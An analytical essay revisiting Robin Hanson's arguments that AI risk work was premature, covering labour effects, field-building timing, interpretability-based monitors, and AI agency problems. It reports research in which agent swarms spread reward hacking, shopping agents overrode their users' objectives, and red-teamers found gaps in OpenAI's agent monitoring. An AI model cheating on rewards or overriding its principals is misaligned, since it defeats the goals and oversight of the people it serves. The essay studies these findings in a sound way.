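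Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argued in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did then. People generally reacted negatively to an earlier version of the claim, including his friends and former colleagues. Furman also distinguished whether AI could replace the staff from whether it should, and the second question matters more for the future. A reader of Hanson's post on the O*NET study described spending years automating other people's jobs, and said that those who felt threatened stopped every project. This kind of resistance remains even when AI can draft a plan for reorganising a firm.

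Hanson's reply about "reorg work" now looks too dismissive of what AI can contribute. Delay is still reasonable to expect, because managers have to approve a new structure, and staff and customers have to accept it. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects change across the economy to take years and probably decades, through a long series of transitions, some of them rapid for the people involved.

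The economist Charles Jones's 2026 "weak links" model gives another reason for delay, which applies even if firms reorganise well. Production needs many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks that machines still do badly limit total output. Suppose a task that originally accounts for a share *s* of costs becomes *g* times as productive, while everything else stays the same. In one simple version of such a model:

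total output = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*g*)

If AI makes half of all work ten times as productive, total output rises by about 82%. If that half becomes a hundred times as productive, the gain is still only 98%, and no improvement to that half alone can more than double output. Moving workers to the remaining tasks would help, but those tasks would still limit output.

This could explain how AI's abilities can grow so fast while GDP growth stays ordinary. But weak links delay rapid growth without preventing it. If machines become extremely productive at 90% of the work, output can rise nearly tenfold, and at 99% nearly a hundredfold. The largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* points out that employment could respond just as unevenly, because people can move to other work only while they still do something better or more cheaply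 than machines. Both Hanson and someone expecting an abrupt change in the 2030s would therefore predict ordinary growth and employment figures in 2026.

Human-level AI would also weaken Hanson's comparison with earlier technologies, since by definition it could plan a reorganisation and learn the remaining jobs. Regulation, construction and public acceptance could still slow its adoption, but a shortage of people who know how to use the technology would matter much less.

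## Whether it was too early to work on AI risk

Hanson told Bergal and Long that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and that its risks will deserve a fair bit of effort at some point. He said the right amount of effort is "not zero at any time", even long before then, because people need to know the subject already to notice when that point has come.

Hanson set no limit on work that fixes problems in systems people already use, and he named computer security and deepfakes as good things to work on in 2019. He thought 100 people were probably enough for abstract thinking about what might go wrong with future AI, and that even 10 might be. Research on models that companies have already built doesn't count towards the 100, so the growth of safety teams since 2019 doesn't by itself contradict his advice.

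Hanson's main complaint was about mind space, his term for the share of attention a topic gets from people who think seriously about the future. He guessed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people thought about the future on the side, and that many of them had settled on AI risk although they could do little about it. He wanted them to divide their attention among scenarios roughly by probability, with some extra for extreme consequences, and imagined a book in which AI risk took up one chapter out of twenty. Bergal answered that many of the people AI Impacts had talked to agreed. According to a correction in the transcript, Bergal meant private conversations, not the interviews.

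### How the case for waiting depends on the date

One reason to wait, according to *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), is that money invested now would grow, leaving far more to spend on analysis later. At a return of 5% a year, savings grow about 130-fold over a century but only about twofold over 15 years.

The risk of saving is that AI arrives before the money is spent. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a dollar always buys the same amount of safety, and unspent money is worthless once AI arrives, then at Hanson's illustrative annual chance of 1 in 200, each year of waiting still raises the expected value of the savings by about 4.5%. Under the same assumptions, the gain disappears when the annual chance reaches about 4.8%, or an average wait of 21 years. Hanson expected later dollars to buy more because researchers will know more by then, which would justify waiting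 even if AI were expected somewhat sooner. But some research has to happen in sequence, so spending a large sum at the end can't make up for the lost years.

The date matters just as much for field building, which means recruiting and training researchers before a problem is pressing. Hanson compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for the study of nuclear war or social media addiction. He said a field is worth building only just before people need it, and that being early by a factor of ten would be "crazy". If a field takes 10 to 15 years to build, starting 200 years ahead is early by more than a factor of ten. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates, around 2050, are about 30 years after the interview. By that estimate, people who began in 2019 were early by a factor of two or three, which is a reasonable margin when nobody knows the date.

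Hanson accepted that the conclusion would change if human-level AI were closer. If it might come within 20 years, he had no objection to Christiano's approach, in which several AI systems together check the safety of a slightly smarter one, which then helps to check the next. "It's okay for him to work on that", Hanson said. The approach treats each system as a black box, so it could work on neural networks like those of 2019. Seven of the 20 years have passed, and the leading models are still neural networks.

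### What early safety research produced

Hanson also doubted that anyone could do much useful safety work without a concrete design. The builders of a nuclear plant need a particular plan before they can ask what would happen if each pipe burst or each strut broke. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he argued that most improvements in control come after people have seen how real systems behave. He wrote that waiting lets design features become entrenched, but that people can pay to change them if control matters enough.

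Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity, is a good test of this. In 2019 Bergal named it as work that might be useful if future AI resembled the systems of that time, and it is now in use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

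The same update also partly supports Hanson. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and moved its effort to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Putting a network's activity into words also depends on capable language models, which barely existed in 2019, so nobody could have built today's monitors then. But people could learn how to study networks and train others to do it. No one can measure how much longer the monitors would have taken without that early work.

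Another early project had a larger effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. The method made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, so it may have hastened the arrival of the systems its inventors were worried about.

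Both projects worked with existing neural networks, which fits Hanson's rule that safety work needs something concrete. But he was wrong to think the field lacked this in 2019, when researchers already had an early version of the design they would need to control.

### Whether problems show themselves in time

Hanson said in the interview that most things go wrong on a small scale first. Each car crash is local and kills few people, so engineers could wait for real crashes before working out how to make cars safer. He was "mostly skeptical" that AI would bring large problems that people must anticipate because no concrete signs will appear until it is too late.

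Many signs of trouble had appeared by late 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. In October, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Hanson expected society to learn this way, through harm followed by lawsuits and repairs, although people are hurt in the process.

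In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu considers it obvious that current models do things that conflict with human objectives. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) measured one such behaviour, cheating, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

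Vaid found this in experiments before it had caused a known disaster, which supports Hanson. The result itself is more troubling for him, because one agent's cheating made its neighbours more likely to cheat, whereas a car crash doesn't make other cars more likely to crash. Failures that spread are less likely to stay small and local, so waiting for them is less safe.

These cases provide little evidence about failures that are rare and irreversible. When small accidents are frequent, people can estimate their rate and test repairs. A system that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave would leave no such record. For this reason, the economist Roger Myerson takes the opposite view to Hanson. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued for trying to understand AI's effects early, in case people discover its potential for harm too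 late to avert it.

### Whether early alarms made later ones less credible

Hanson worried that early warnings about AI risk would do harm. Enthusiasts for space colonisation have been saying for 50 years that its time has come, he said, so people will dismiss the claim even when it is true. He distinguished warning that a pipe could break from warning that it will break soon, which loses credibility each time the pipe holds. He thought a hundred experts could keep to the first kind of warning, but 100,000 fans would not.

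Some people did react this way in 2026. After current and former Anthropic employees said they believed AI might wipe out humanity, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained of being told "(again)" that the problem was especially urgent. Weariness was not the only reason for suspicion, since Benthall also noted that AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued that believing such warnings blindly distracts from economic and social disruption.

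But the warnings also reached more people than ever. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), published by a centre that polls economists, observed in September that AI risk "seems to have gone mainstream". Politicians responded in different ways. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax in September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Three weeks later he set up a task force on superintelligence, and in November he accepted the idea of guardrails and then spoke against robust regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI.

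Decades of early alarm therefore didn't stop people from listening, though they may have listened less than they otherwise would have. Polling is consistent with people listening less. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults, although the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. The public may have learned to distrust forecasts about AI, or the staff may be too optimistic about their own product.

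Hanson cites computer security as a field where warnings are done well, with careful experts and no crowd exaggerating on their behalf. He says most firms ignore these experts anyway. The National Cyber Security Centre said in November that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Many organisations failed to prepare even though the warnings were careful and credible, so a quieter AI risk movement might not have achieved more.

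### Whether competition and law can keep AI under control

Bergal and Long also asked about dangers that don't require Foom. In 2019 Christiano had described a slower failure. Machine learning is better at pursuing goals people can measure, such as profit or the number of complaints, than at pursuing what they want. People who rely on it could gradually lose influence over society's direction. Systems that seek influence could also become entrenched, until many of them fail together and nobody can recover.

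*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) treats this as an agency problem, which arises when you pay someone to act for you but can't see everything they know and do. Economists have studied such problems at length, and Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, where it's far from obvious that the child does worse when the candidates are smarter.

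Christiano replied that the standard models assume both the employer and the agent are perfectly rational, so they leave out the difference in intelligence that causes the problem. The child can lose when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because keeping up then means handing over more and more decisions. Hanson answered that some models pair an employer of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent, and that the losses in them are not huge. Other commenters made the more serious objection that much of this literature assumes contracts can be enforced, when a contract protects the weaker party only if someone stronger will enforce it.

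A later comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the people they worked for. The experiment shows that AI agents do have agency problems, but not whether those problems grow with intelligence. Hanson's fallback argument was that even severe agency problems wouldn't justify trying to solve them so far in advance, which depends on how far away advanced AI is.

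In 2022 Hanson wrote that he instead expected many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability, which would slowly take over particular tasks. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army might do more damage before its owners could cut off its supplies, but he pointed out that societies already deal with coups by human managers and generals. Liability insurance would cover harm to bystanders. He asked why people who reject Foom still treat AI risk as urgent.

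One answer to the claim that it was too early to work on AI risk is that advanced AI may arrive sooner than the claim assumes. Another is that competition and insurance work best when failures are independent. A firm can switch to another supplier if one AI misbehaves, but not if every supplier's AI has the same fault. No insurer could pay for a failure that affected most of the economy at once.

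*AI Risk, Again* (Hanson, 2023) restated the position after ChatGPT's release. Hanson still expected the move to an economy dominated by AI to come "in the next few centuries". Judging by past growth, he thought the transition would take about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal systems that don't do what their owners want. He feared that regulation would stop progress rather than slow it, as he believes it did with nuclear power.

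The estimate of a decade for the next transition is based on only three earlier ones: the origin of humans, farming and industry. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* pointed out that three cases are far too few to predict the length of a fourth. Another reply disputed Hanson's claim that large parts of the world had taken off together in each transition, arguing that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa and then displaced their relatives.

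*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) questions whether economic trends can be used to assess AI risk at all, since they can't tell you whether a 100-megaton bomb would kill everyone. To find that out, you have to work out what the bomb would do. The paper partly accepts Hanson's comparison with people in 1500 trying to control modern organisations, but objects that those people were not facing something much more intelligent than themselves within a decade or two. The bomb example shows that trends cannot rule out a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that one is likely, because physicists understand explosions far better than anyone understands how an AI might improve itself.

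One commenter on the rebuttal fairly argued, in Hanson's favour, that critics can't use an AI's superior intelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Another responded that companies' training set-ups included nothing to halt a run when a model became dangerous. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) partly supports this response. When METR and Redwood Research began testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since begun to monitor those runs for its most capable models. Outside testers found the gap before any known disaster, but it still existed in 2026, when agents were already doing much of the company's work.

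The commentator Richard Hanania reports that Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world below 1% (*Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, 2023). Under Hanson's rule for mind space, that scenario would deserve about 1% of the attention people give to the future, plus some extra for its extreme consequences. The figure excludes slower ways of losing control, one of which Hanson thinks is likely.

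### AIs as descendants whose values will drift

Hanania also reports Hanson's prediction that artificial life will eventually take over the earth and will probably not be much like us. Hanson is calmer about this than most because he expects much the same from human descendants. He said in the interview that each generation has had to accept that it could not control later ones and that they would hold different values. With no limit on such changes, values follow something like a random walk and can end up anywhere.

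*ai fear is mostly fear of future* (Hanson, 2023) argues from three premises: culture can change people greatly, it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. It concludes that humanity's descendants will soon have very different values, with or without AI, and that they may live alongside people alive today and be more powerful than them. The "next century or so" is noticeably sooner than the "few centuries" of *AI Risk, Again*, and such an acceleration so soon would leave less time to prepare for anything.

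Hanson used the argument again when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training reveals little about what a powerful AI will eventually want, and that the AI will kill people to get most of the things it might want. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objected that their reasoning would apply equally to any descendants changed by selection or training. He also doubted that all influence over AI must come early, since people might have a long time to respond to its behaviour and reward what they like.

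The comparison is weakest when it comes to biology. However much a human culture changes, its members still need food, air and a habitable planet, and they raise children who depend on them. An AI might need none of these things, so its values could change so much that keeping people alive would serve no purpose. Hanson acknowledged some of the difference in the 2023 post, where he granted that a whole world of gradually changing descendants is more likely than a single runaway AI to respect the property of older minds, but warned that even this is far from assured.

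His argument also doesn't settle whether people should accept the drift. Earlier generations couldn't control what their descendants valued, but that is no reason to give up control where someone has it. Developers choose what to train an AI on in far more detail than parents choose a child's culture. Falk Lieder, a commenter on the 2025 post, argued that some odd results of evolution, such as the human taste for artificial sweeteners, were predictable, and that researchers might predict and prevent similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasticism in the same way. If Lieder is even partly right, early research on how training shapes an AI's goals has a use that Hanson's comparison with past generations leaves out.
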